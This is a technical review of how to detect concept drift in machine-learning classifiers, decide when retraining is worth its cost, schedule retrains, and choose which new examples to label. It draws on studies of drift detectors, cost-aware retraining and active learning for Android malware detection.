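A model that adapts quickly can prevent a separate drift detector from working. Minato and colleagues call this the blind spot paradox. CUSUM raises an alarm only if the excess errors add up to its threshold λ. If the error rate jumps by Δe and the model needs W examples to recover, the sum rises to only about

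(Δe − δ) · W

where δ is the detector's tolerance. Once the model has recovered, the sum falls again. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50, CUSUM needed about 208 examples to detect a jump of 0.25. If the model recovers after 100, the sum reaches only about 24 and the detector misses the drift.

To measure the effect, Minato and colleagues moved the boundary between two classes by different amounts and monitored an adaptive random forest of ten trees with CUSUM. At a threshold of 50, the detector found fewer than 1% of drifts of any size. At 25, it detected none that raised the error rate by less than 0.11, 92% of those that raised it by about 0.33, and only 4% of those that raised it by 0.50. The largest drifts were hard to detect because the forest adapted to them fastest. On average, the detector's sum peaked at about 33 for jumps in the error rate of 0.19 to 0.25, but at only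 19 for a jump of 0.50. A threshold of 8 avoided this problem but produced the false alarms described earlier.

The forest recovers from drift almost entirely by updating the leaves of its existing trees, and replacing old trees contributes very little. Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of drift with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary leaf updates removed 98.6% of the extra errors that a frozen forest would have made. The first tree replacement removed 0.71%, and later ones removed 0.56%.

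Those small shares still affected the detector. For a jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 50, it caught 49 of 100 drifts when the forest couldn't replace any trees, 18 when the forest could replace one, and none when the forest worked normally. Of 1,000 extra errors that a frozen forest would have made, the leaf updates leave only about 14, and the first replacement removes about seven of those. This can keep a sum that was close to the threshold from reaching it.

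Detectors that compare two parts of a window avoid this problem because they don't depend on errors accumulating. In 1,080 simulated drifts in financial data, Page-Hinkley caught none when it monitored the adaptive forest, but 932 when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree. ADWIN caught 1,063 with the adaptive forest, and KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to recent results, caught all 1,080. However, the classifiers made no errors before these drifts. On simulated streams where the normal error rate was above zero, KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per 1,000 examples. It caught 71% of drifts, compared with 89% for ADWIN and 93% for CUSUM.

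ADWIN also has to check for drift often enough. In River, a data-stream library, a separate ADWIN detector checks every 32 examples by default, while the detectors inside the forest check after every example. With those settings, the separate detector missed more than half of the drifts that raised the error rate by over 0.35. When it also checked after every example, it missed fewer than 5% of the drifts that raised the error rate by over 0.30.

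On noisy data, the forest can instead cause false alarms. Its internal detectors sometimes replace a good tree by mistake, and the new tree, trained on little data, makes extra errors that look like drift. On a stream of insect recordings with one real change, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the forest and seven when it monitored a single tree.

A missed alarm does little harm to accuracy, because the adaptive forest has already recovered, but it matters if somebody should investigate the cause of the drift. Minato and colleagues found that drift stays visible in a forest without internal detectors, where Page-Hinkley caught 913 of the 1,080 financial drifts. After the most severe shift in the boundary experiment, though, that kind of forest was about 75% accurate, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. A maintainer could use the adaptive forest for predictions and the other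 only for alarms, but would have to train both.

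## When is it worth retraining, and what should trigger it?

Retraining takes computing time, and people have to collect the data, test the new model and deploy it. It is worthwhile only if the new model prevents enough errors to justify that time and work. A drift alarm alone is not enough to decide whether to retrain, because it shows that the data have changed but not how many errors a new model would prevent or how serious those errors would be.

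### Two costs on one scale

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up both costs over T periods, such as months:

total cost = e · N · (α · R + Σ error_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here N is the number of predictions per period, e is the cost of one wrong prediction, and R is the number of retrains. The term error_t is the error rate, in period t, of whichever model is then in use. If one retrain costs c, then

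α = c / (e · N)

So α compares the cost of a retrain with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. (It has nothing to do with the false-alarm parameter of drift detectors, which has the same symbol.)

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions a month, each error costs $1 and a retrain costs $500, so α = 0.05. A new model loses one percentage point of accuracy a month. If the maintainer retrains every k months, the model is between 0 and k − 1 months old, so its average loss of accuracy is 0.01 · (k − 1) / 2. Leaving aside the errors that even a new model makes, the monthly cost as a share of e · N is

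0.05/k + 0.01 · (k − 1) / 2

| Months between retrains | Retraining ($ a month) | Extra errors ($ a month) | Total ($ a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 3 | 167 | 100 | 267 |
| 4 | 125 | 150 | 275 |
| 6 | 83 | 250 | 333 |
| 12 | 42 | 550 | 592 |

Retraining every three months is cheapest. If accuracy falls by δ per period, the best interval is about √(2α/δ), which is 3.2 months here. A rough estimate of the retraining cost α is good enough, because quadrupling the cost only doubles the interval. A maintainer who thought a retrain cost $1,000 would retrain every four or five months and pay $275 or $300 a month instead of $267.

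The example assumes that accuracy declines steadily, but real classifiers often lose accuracy in jumps. Retraining once soon after a single sudden drift recovers most of the loss, and further scheduled retraining adds little.

Comparing policies also requires putting a cost on errors. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* followed its loan model over nine years, counting 5 units for each retrain and 1 for each recalibration, which only adjusts the model's probabilities. Retraining every year cost 45 units and gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.661. A policy that acted only on signs of drift gave 0.641. The paper reports a cost of 12 units for that policy, but the one retrain and two recalibrations it lists add up to 7. Either way, these figures don't show which policy was better for the lender, because they leave out the cost of ranking applicants less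 accurately.

For a single decision, *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule:

retrain if P(drift) > cost of a needless retrain / cost of missing the drift

If a needless retrain costs $500 and a missed drift would cost $2,000 before the next chance to retrain, the maintainer should retrain once the probability of drift passes 25%. A detector's false-alarm rate measures how often the alarm would sound if nothing had changed, so the maintainer also needs to know how common drift is to estimate its probability after an alarm. The paper suggests assuming a higher probability of drift around product launches and price changes, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

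### Estimating what a new model would gain

Regol and colleagues forecast error rates with a method called UPF, which starts from a short history of past datasets and the models trained on them. They test the old models on later data to see how quickly such models have lost accuracy. In most of their experiments, testing across seven past periods gave 21 error rates.

A linear regression then predicts the error rate of any model, even one that doesn't exist yet, on any future dataset. Its inputs are the date of the model, the date of the data, the gap between them, and how far the average feature values have recently moved. Each forecast is a probability distribution instead of a single number because the regression is fitted to only 21 results.

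UPF uses these forecasts to compare the total future cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current model. It picks the option with the lower predicted 95th-percentile cost. After each period, it adds the new results to its history and refits the regression.

Regol and colleagues also derived a quick check on whether retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that a model's error rate can change if its training data end one period later. The best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrains, so if this number is below 1, the maintainer should keep the old model. This limit is loose. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, although the best schedule had no retrains once α reached about 0.5.

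An earlier method, CARA, estimates the loss from the latest labelled data instead of forecasting it. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) introduces it for systems whose labelled data differ from the cases they must predict. Its example is an estate agent whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio flat prices change, a detector that monitors all sales may raise an alarm, but a new model would hardly help these customers.

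CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on examples that resemble the customers' questions. For a question q, a model M and a batch D of labelled examples (x, y), the cost of keeping the model is

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · loss(M, x, y)

The similarity sim(q, x) is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as inputs get further apart. CARA adds this up over all current questions and subtracts the same sum computed on the model's original training batch. The subtraction matters when customers start asking about harder cases while the concept stays the same. The model then makes more errors, but a new model would make them too.

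One version of CARA retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when the total cost since the last retrain does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data.

### What cost-aware rules save

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested CARA with random forests on three real datasets, tuning it on the first 25 of 100 batches. On Electricity, the threshold version's cost was 8% above that of the best possible schedule, computed with hindsight. Retraining at every alarm was 286% above it with ADWIN and 157% above it with DDM. CARA was 6% above the best schedule on airline delays and 26% above it on forest cover, compared with 57% to 100% for the detectors on those datasets.

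On Electricity and forest cover, CARA retrained less than the detectors but was less accurate. Averaged over all the retraining costs tested, it retrained 2.4 times on Electricity and was 68% accurate, while ADWIN retrained 20 times and was 72% accurate. On forest cover, accuracy was 66% for CARA and 80% for ADWIN. On airline delays, CARA retrained more often on average than either detector (28 times, compared with 24 for ADWIN and 11 for DDM). But it retrained often when the retraining cost was low and rarely when it was high, while the detectors don't take the cost into account. CARA's better accuracy than the detectors, reported in the paper's abstract, holds when the retraining cost is low but not on average. The comparison also favours CARA because it measures cost with CARA's own similarity-weighted estimate of errors.

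Regol and colleagues scored the methods on actual errors over eight periods. The table shows how much worse each method did than the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of values of α. This version of ADWIN checked for changes in the labels rather than in the model's errors.

| Dataset | UPF (%) | CARA, threshold (%) | CARA, fixed interval (%) | ADWIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5 | 12.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 |
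| Flight delays | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Spam reviews | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Game reviews | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Animals in wildlife photos | 22.1 | 58.2 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| Artificial, inputs change | 2.8 | 3.1 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Artificial, labelling rule changes | 6.5 | 15.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the other. No method helped much on the two review datasets. The large gap on wildlife photos comes from only three trials, compared with ten for the other datasets.

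On the Electricity dataset, when retraining carried a low penalty (α = 0.1), the best schedule retrained 5.6 times on average and gave 83% accuracy. UPF retrained 2.5 times and gave 75%, while CARA's threshold version retrained only 0.3 times and gave 66%. When retraining carried a high penalty (α = 0.9), UPF almost never retrained, which was the right choice.

At that higher cost, CARA and the best schedule both kept the original model without retraining, yet their reported costs were 2.78 and 2.68. Scheduling can't explain that difference, which is slightly larger than UPF's lead over CARA at the same setting (0.09). UPF's advantage there may therefore not be real.

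UPF also depends on models ageing in a regular pattern. On the game reviews, where accuracy changed irregularly, it did worse than other methods when retraining costs were low, because it retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times. A regression on past ageing also cannot predict a sudden drift without precedent.

### How few retrains are enough?

If each retrain is very expensive, the maintainer may want to know how few retrains still give good accuracy. Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, first solved this problem for stable data. They assumed that the labels contain no noise, that the model can represent the true concept, and that its expected error never rises as it gets more training data. Under these assumptions, a model retrained after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 examples and so on makes at most twice as many expected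 errors as one retrained after every example. This schedule takes 20 retrains for a stream of a million examples.

In the proof, a model trained on 512 examples stays in use for the next 512. Between examples 256 and 512, a model retrained after every example had less data, so its error rate was at least as high. The first model predicts on twice as many examples, so its expected errors are at most twice the other's on those 256. The same bound holds for each stretch, so adding them up gives the factor of two.

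If the error rate falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^a with a below 1, even fewer retrains are enough, about log log T for a stream of T examples. With a = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the schedule has three retrains, after about 136, 1,585 and 5,412 examples. When Sima and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, the neural network made three to four times as many errors as one updated after every image. The theory allows for a constant factor like this, but many maintainers would rather retrain a few more times.

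Drift requires more retraining because the schedule has to start again after each sudden change in the concept. Sima and colleagues' algorithm monitors the current model's errors and, when there are more than chance and normal learning would explain, drops the older data and restarts the schedule. Its total error is of the same order as if it had known when the changes happened. Nine evenly spaced changes in a million examples create ten stretches of 100,000, each needing about 17 retrains, or about 170 in total.

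Under continuous drift, the number of retrains grows in proportion to the length of the stream, T. If the distribution moves by at most γ with each example, about T · γ^(1/3) retrains are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ at one in a million, that is one retrain per 100 examples. If the drift is eight times slower, half as many are enough. The average error is also of order γ^(1/3), the same cube root as in Barve and Long's limits on tolerable drift. The proof does not rule out that fewer retrains would be enough.

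Sima and colleagues also studied rules that time retraining using only observed errors, without knowledge of how quickly the model learns. They proved that with a budget of two retrains, every such rule does badly in at least one of two situations, where its expected error exceeds the best achievable with the same budget by a factor that grows as a power of T. The result doesn't apply to the doubling schedule because that schedule uses many more retrains. With a very small budget, a maintainer needs some prior knowledge of the model's learning curve, for instance from earlier retrains.

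### Waiting for enough new data

After a sudden drift, the maintainer also has to decide how long to collect new data before retraining. A model trained on too few examples fits their noise, but waiting for more keeps the outdated model in use. DDM, for example, trains on the examples that arrived between its warning and its alarm, even if there are too few.

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that estimates the right amount without training any trial models. They designed it for forecasting from sensor readings and similar series, and it assumes that the data follow a dynamical system:

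x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + noise

Under this assumption, similar states lead to similar next states. Once the new data cover the system's behaviour well enough, past moments that resemble the present should predict the next reading better than an average over all past moments.

After a drift alarm, CALIPER repeats four steps with every new reading:

1. It rescales the data collected since the alarm and sets aside the latest reading as a test.
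2. It weights each earlier state by exp(−θ · r), where r is its distance from the current state divided by the average distance. A higher θ concentrates the weight on the closest states. At the highest θ, the weighted data must be worth at least 3(d + 1) equally weighted examples, where d is the number of variables. For a car with five sensors, that is 18.
3. For seven values of θ from 0 to 16, it fits a small weighted linear regression, predicts the latest reading and adds the error to a running total for that θ.
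4. If the totals never rise as θ increases, it triggers retraining on all the data since the alarm. Otherwise it waits for more.

Fujiwara and colleagues compared CALIPER with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings, using data on human motion, a simulated chemical plant, cars and chaotic systems. The best fixed size varied widely. With a small neural network and ADWIN alarms, the mean squared error on human motion was 9.9, 23.9 and 11.0 for the three sizes, and 7.1 with CALIPER. On the chemical plant, 512 readings did about as well as CALIPER (both 1.8). But CALIPER didn't always come close to the best choice. With kernel ridge regression, a smooth nonlinear method, its error on the chemical plant was 2.06, compared with 1.85 for a fixed 128 readings and 1.78 for incremental updates.

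The test has no obvious use for many classifiers, because one input doesn't determine the next. This is true of emails from unrelated senders and of loan applications. Fujiwara and colleagues also warn that distances become unreliable when the inputs have very many dimensions, as raw images do. Maintainers of such classifiers can instead set aside some of the new labelled examples and check whether accuracy on them is still rising as the training set grows, but this requires training trial models and keeping those examples out of the training set.

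### Schedules against alarms

A new model also takes time to train and deploy. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) included this delay in 3,933 simulated runs, most of which allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains. After each trigger, the old model stayed in use for 3 to 2,050 more examples, depending on the run, and no other retrain could start during that time.

Dasari compared three retraining policies with never retraining. The first retrained at fixed, even intervals over the stream, the second when the error rate over the latest 200 examples passed a threshold, and the third when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. The model was always logistic regression. In half of the comparisons it also took a gradient step after every labelled example, and in the other half it was frozen between retrains.

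The artificial streams had 10,000 examples, with drift starting at the midpoint. The streams from two real datasets, LUFlow and LendingClub, had 50,000. The task in LUFlow is to recognise malicious network traffic, and the task in LendingClub is to predict loan defaults. The table gives average accuracy after the drift, in per cent.

| Data | Incremental updates | Schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
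|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Yes | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| Network traffic | Yes | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Loans | Yes | 70.2 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Artificial | No | 65.8 | 61.1 | 58.1 | 50.5 |
| Network traffic | No | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 28.7 |
| Loans | No | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 48.9 |

With incremental updates, the choice of retraining policy made almost no difference. Before the experiment, Dasari set criteria for a difference that would matter in practice, including a gap of more than two percentage points. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met them, even at the longest delay, because the model had already adapted by the time a policy triggered a retrain. On the loan data, retraining slightly reduced accuracy, because each replacement learned from a small recent sample and lost what the old model had learned.

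For frozen models, 44 of 54 comparisons showed a difference that mattered, and retraining on a schedule had the highest average on all three datasets. On the loans, a frozen model retrained on a schedule came within about a point of the best incremental one, so incremental updates don't always bring the larger gain. They can also fail with other types of model. In Fujiwara and colleagues' tests on human motion, the small neural network had a mean squared error of 413 with incremental updates, compared with 7.1 when CALIPER triggered full retraining.

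The ranking of policies also depended on the kind of drift. The next table gives the accuracy of frozen models on the artificial streams. It lists Dasari's "gradual drift" as incremental drift because the labelling rule moves steadily over 1,000 examples.

| Policy | Sudden (%) | Incremental (%) | Recurring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
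| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrained | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule's leads on sudden and incremental drift are statistically significant, but it trails on recurring drift by a margin that isn't significant and may be partly a coincidence of timing. The recurring concept switched every 1,000 examples, and with a budget of ten retrainings the schedule also retrained every 1,000, so each new model probably learned a concept that had just ended. With a budget of five, no policy could respond to every switch.

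### Why the alarms did badly

The error threshold triggered most of its retrains before the drift. Dasari set it at 27% for the artificial streams, where the normal error rate was 23.8%. In a window of 200 examples, that rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so about one window in eight would exceed the threshold without any drift. Retraining didn't stop these alarms, because a new model can't remove errors caused by noise.

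With a delay of 11 examples, the shortest in the main experiment, the policy used its whole retraining budget before the drift. Its accuracy after a sudden drift was 49.3%, about the same as with no retraining. With a delay of 520 examples, its accuracy rose to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average, because the long delay blocked most of the false alarms and left about half of the policy's retrains for after the drift. A minimum gap between retrains, or a reserve that early alarms can't use, would probably have had the same effect without slowing deployment. The schedule's advantage is therefore partly due to the policy's badly tuned threshold.

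ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its budget when the model was frozen and the drift was incremental. Dasari's settings may explain this. With a window of 500 examples and a false-alarm parameter of 0.002, the basic ADWIN formula raises an alarm only if the error rates in the older and newer halves of the window differ by at least 23.5 percentage points. The sudden drift raised a frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, which was barely enough, and ADWIN missed it in some runs. The incremental drift spread a similar rise over 1,000 examples, so the two halves never differed by more than about 7 points.

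If Dasari's detector used that formula, a longer window would have helped. When the model was updated incrementally, the detector triggered only about one retrain per run, because the updates corrected the model before errors built up.

Deployment delay also affected the schedule. A budget of 20 retrains over 10,000 examples means one every 500 examples. If training and deployment take 520 examples each time, the next retrain comes due while the last is still in progress and the system skips it, so only about ten of the 20 happen. To avoid this, the maintainer has to keep the total delay shorter than the interval between retrains.

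The lost retrains reduce accuracy only slightly after a single drift, because one retrain on new data is enough to recover most of the loss. In the main experiment, going from the shortest to the longest delay lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than one point on sudden and incremental drift. It lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on recurring drift, because a delay of 520 examples takes up half of the time before the next switch. Delays matter even more if new kinds of data come and go faster than the retraining cycle.

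### Datasets where retraining made no difference

Dasari considered five real datasets and rejected three. The largest rejected one, IEEE-CIS, contains 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Between its first and second halves, 190 of 428 features changed significantly, but a model trained on the earlier data didn't consistently get worse. With 295,000 examples in each half, even a gap of half a percentage point between the two distributions is significant at the 0.1% level on a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. A maintainer who retrained whenever features changed significantly would often have retrained unnecessarily.

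ADWIN did no better on the fraud data, although it monitored errors instead of features. In 51 of 54 trial settings, it used up its budget on false alarms before the chosen drift point. Dasari attributes this to fraud being rare, which made the error rate very unstable.

Another rejected dataset, from a wind farm, had too few usable years to build several independent tests. The last rejected dataset came from pump sensors. The model was over 99.97% accurate on it both before and after Dasari added artificial drift, so no policy could improve on another.

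Screening out such data makes sense for comparing policies, but it means the results can't show how often retraining is needed. The drift in the remaining data was also partly artificial, because Dasari added changes to both real datasets. On the network traffic, the frozen model was right only 28.7% of the time after the drift. With two classes, reversing all its answers would have made it right 71.3% of the time. The added drift must therefore have reversed much of the old relation between inputs and labels, which is more severe than most of the ageing researchers have measured.

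The advice to prefer incremental updates has two other limits. The retrained and updated models were the same simple linear type, which favours updating because a full retrain could gain little over gradient steps. Labels also arrived immediately, and delayed labels would slow both incremental updates and error-based alarms.

### Where the studies disagree

Dasari and Regol et al. agree that a drift alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain. ADWIN wasn't the best policy on any of Regol et al.'s seven datasets, and it was never the best policy for Dasari's frozen models. The studies disagree on whether a fixed schedule is better than ADWIN. A schedule beat ADWIN on average on all three of Dasari's datasets, but ADWIN cost less than CARA's fixed interval on six of Regol et al.'s seven.

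Much of the conflict comes from how each study accounts for the cost of retraining. Dasari gave every policy a budget of retrains and measured only accuracy, so a cautious detector gained nothing from the retrains it saved and could lose accuracy by skipping them. Regol and colleagues add α to the total cost for every retrain, which penalizes a schedule that retrains unnecessarily. Dasari's setup matches that of a maintainer who has already paid for a monthly retrain, while Regol and colleagues' matches that of one who pays for each retrain separately. The studies also differ in other ways, such as what ADWIN monitored and how the interval was chosen, so it is hard to say how much of the conflict would remain if both used the same measure.

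Mahadevan and Mathioudakis included a cost for every retrain and still found that their tuned interval had a lower cost than ADWIN on all their datasets. Timing can still matter despite both results. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) compared a learned policy with a fixed schedule when labels arrived late. The learned policy, which retrained cautiously, did better. Because both retrained equally often, its advantage must have come from choosing better moments.

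## Which new examples should people label?

Detecting real drift, updating a model and retraining it all require true labels, which in many applications people have to produce one at a time. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, note that a single label may require a quality inspection. According to Haque and colleagues, more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can review 80 apps a day, which over a month is less than 1% of that number.

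The labelling budget is the number or share of examples that people can label. Active learning uses the current model's outputs to choose those examples. In the boundary example, suppose the labels contain no noise and the maintainer can pick any input between 0 and 1. The label at 0.5 shows which half contains the boundary, the next label halves that range again, and ten labels narrow it to about 0.001. With random inputs, the gap around the boundary averages about 2/n after n labels, so the same precision takes about 2,000 labels. The reduction is smaller in practice, because labels contain noise and most models have far more than one number to learn.

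### Deciding as each example arrives

A maintainer who can store a month of data can rank all the new examples and send the top few hundred to people for labeling. When examples arrive in a stream, the maintainer may have to decide immediately whether to have each one labeled. A factory, for instance, may have only a short time to take a sample while the product can still be traced. Cacciarelli and Kulahci compare this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant at the interview, before meeting the later ones.

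The standard rules for this situation come from *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) and an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Active Learning with Evolving Streaming Data* (2011). The simplest rule is to choose examples at random, so with a budget of 5%, each example has a 5% chance of going to a person.

Another rule is to request a label whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. The right threshold is hard to know in advance. As the model's confidence rises with training, requests can stop. After the inputs shift, confidence may fall below 80% on so many examples that the labeling budget soon runs out.

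A variable threshold θ adjusts itself. After each request it shrinks, and after each example that it passes over it grows:

request: θ ← θ · (1 − s)

no request: θ ← θ · (1 + s)

The published experiments used a step s of 0.01. The table uses 0.05 to make the changes easier to follow, and starts θ at 0.80.

| Example | Model's confidence | Threshold | Request a label? | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
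| 1 | 0.95 | 0.800 | No | 0.840 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.840 | Yes | 0.798 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.798 | Yes | 0.758 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.758 | No | 0.796 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.796 | No | 0.836 |

A fixed threshold of 0.80 would have picked examples 3 and 4. The variable rule picked example 2 because the threshold had just risen, and skipped example 4 because two requests in a row had lowered it. If drift suddenly lowers the model's confidence on every example, the threshold falls until only the least certain ones qualify.

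A separate counter blocks all requests once the labelled share reaches the budget. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (Luong, Nguyen and Liew, 2020) proves that the variable rule uses at most half of the stream's labels on average, even if the budget allows more. The threshold moves up and down in almost equal steps, so it settles only when the rule requests labels about as often as it skips examples.

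The same balance also makes the rule less selective when the budget is small. In the version Luong and colleagues describe, the threshold stays fixed while the counter is blocking requests. With a budget of 5%, the counter allows a request about once every 20 examples, and the rule then checks about two examples before it requests a label. It therefore picks an example from the less certain half of the stream, whereas a system that stored all 20 could pick the least certain one.

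### Where the model is confidently wrong

Rules based on low confidence work well when the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.6, because the model is least certain near 0.5. Suppose instead that the boundary stays at 0.5 but every input above 0.9 becomes negative. The logistic model from the earlier example gives an input of 0.95 a 99.99% chance of being positive. A tenth of its predictions are now wrong, but a rule with a fixed confidence threshold never requests labels in that region. The labels it requests around 0.5 agree with the model as often as before, so an error-based drift detector that receives only these labels can't detect the change.

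This is the main weakness of uncertainty sampling, and Žliobaitė and colleagues designed their strategies to address it. A variable threshold partly helps. If it starts at 0.80 and grows by 1% with each confident prediction, it passes 1 after 23 in a row, and the next example then gets a label however confident the model is. But a steady supply of uncertain examples keeps the threshold low.

A randomised threshold is more dependable. For each example, the system multiplies θ by a random number centred on 1. If θ is 0.80 and the random number has a standard deviation of 0.25, the product exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, so even the most confident prediction has some chance of being checked. Žliobaitė and colleagues also proposed splitting the stream at random, using uncertainty sampling on one part and labelling randomly chosen examples from the other. Both sets of labels train the model,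 but the drift detector uses only the second set because it is a fair sample of the stream.

If the model is wrong on a tenth of all inputs, 29 random labels have a 95% chance of including at least one of its errors. If the budget allows labeling 5% of examples and a fifth of those are chosen at random, collecting 29 random labels takes about 2,900 examples. A change that affected only 1% of inputs would take about ten times as long to find.

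Luong and colleagues also request labels for some confident predictions, chosen at random, but only to use up any labelling budget beyond 50% of the data. With a budget B above that level, each confident prediction has a 2 · (B − 0.5) chance of being checked, which is 40% when B is 70%. On Forest Covertype, their classifier was 95.66% accurate with 70% of the labels and 95.71% with all of them. Few organisations can label even a tenth of their data, though, so most would get no random checks from this formula.

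Aguiar and Cano (2024), in *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, vary the budget instead of the threshold. When a detector reports drift, their system allows more labels for a set period so that the model can learn the new concept quickly. On seven artificial generators and seven real streams, it outperformed established strategies with a similar number of labels or fewer. But the extra labels come only after an alarm. With a 5% budget, the CUSUM detector in the earlier example would take 4,160 cases to collect the 208 labels it needs. If the errors are in a region where the model is confident and no cases are labeled, the detector may never raise an alarm.

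### Late labels and one-sided labels

Label delay slows the update and also leads to worse choices of examples. Suppose people label 5% of a stream and each label arrives 1,000 examples after the request. The system then makes about 50 requests before it gets the first label. If a new kind of app has just appeared, most of those requests may be for near-identical examples of it, although the first few would have been enough. Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe the same problem for large batches, where the model can't adjust between choices as it could if it got one label at a time. The usual remedy is to require the chosen examples to differ from one another. Even a well-chosen set is of little use for learning a concept that disappears before its labels arrive.

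Many organisations learn the true label only for cases that their classifier has flagged. A bank investigates suspicious card payments but not the rest, so it learns about missed fraud only if a customer complains. This creates the confident-region problem on a larger scale in the training data, because cases the model classifies as harmless go unlabelled.

It also distorts the measured accuracy. As the classifier in the LAMDA study aged, it came to miss 64% of malware, but it also raised fewer false alarms. If malicious and harmless apps are equally common, the share of alarms that are correct barely changes, from 97.3% to 96.5%. Analysts who checked only the alarms would have thought the detector was still working well. A random sample of the unflagged apps would have revealed the missed malware, since about 40% of them would have been malicious.

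### How far a few hundred labels go

The most detailed tests of active learning under drift have used Android malware. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, used a design that later experiments followed. They trained a classifier on apps from 2012 in the API Graph dataset. Each month until the end of 2018, they added labels for a fixed number of new apps, updated the model and tested it on the next month's apps.

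A classifier that never got new labels missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, about 5% of the new apps, the best earlier selection method reduced this to 14%. The new method reduced it to 9% and cut false alarms from 0.86% to 0.48% of harmless apps. In one setting, it matched the earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. On a second dataset, covering 2019 to 2021, its F1 was between 9% and 16.5% higher than the best earlier method's, depending on the labeling budget.

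Part of the gain came from a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend only on the classifier's confidence. The model converts each app into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these so that distances between apps follow three rules. Two malicious apps from the same family should be as close as possible. Two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should be at most a distance m apart. A harmless app and a malicious one should be at least 2m apart.

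To score a new app, the system treats the predicted label as correct, pairs the app with known ones and measures how badly the pairs break the rules. An app classified as harmless that lies close to known malware gets a high score and goes to an analyst. Chen and colleagues found that their method picked out apps from the family that caused the most missed detections, while the best earlier method did not.

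McFadden and colleagues show how the benefit depends on the labeling budget. Their detector, DRMD, learns from rewards and penalties for its classifications, with malware weighted about ten times as heavily as harmless apps. They compared it with the best of three conventional classifiers. All the detectors used Drebin-style features and received labels each month for the apps they classified with the least certainty. The table gives the AUT, the average F1 over time.

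| Labels a month | Conventional, 2022–2023 | DRMD, 2022–2023 | Conventional, 2015–2018 | DRMD, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The first 50 labels a month helped the conventional classifiers more than the next 350 did. Once any labels were available, the type of classifier made little difference, except at 400 labels on the older dataset, where DRMD was well behind. Each DRMD score comes from a single run, so gaps of one or two hundredths may be due to chance. On a compact set of 379 features, DRMD was ahead in seven of the eight settings with new labels, though all scores were lower with those features.

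DRMD can also leave an app unclassified and send it to an analyst. In one experiment, only these apps were labeled for retraining. With a high penalty for leaving apps unclassified, DRMD sent analysts about three apps a month from the 2015–2018 data and had an AUT of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for a version that never retrained. When McFadden and colleagues also labeled the least certain of the other apps, bringing the total to 50 a month, the AUT rose to 0.68. A minimum number of labels each month is therefore a sensible precaution when labeling depends on which apps the model leaves unclassified.

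### Does careful choice beat random choice?

These comparisons show that new labels help, but only a test against random choice with the same budget can measure the benefit of choosing which examples to label. Haque and colleagues ran such a test for CITADEL, a detector that combines analysts' labels with pseudo-labels, which the model itself assigns. The table gives CITADEL's average F1, in per cent, with 400 labels a month. The MaMaDroid dataset consists of LAMDA apps described by a different set of features.

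| How the apps were chosen | API Graph, 2013–2018 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2025 | LAMDA, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 67.2 | 26.2 | 30.9 |
| Random | 79.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Nearest the decision boundary | 92.3 | 42.7 | 75.7 |
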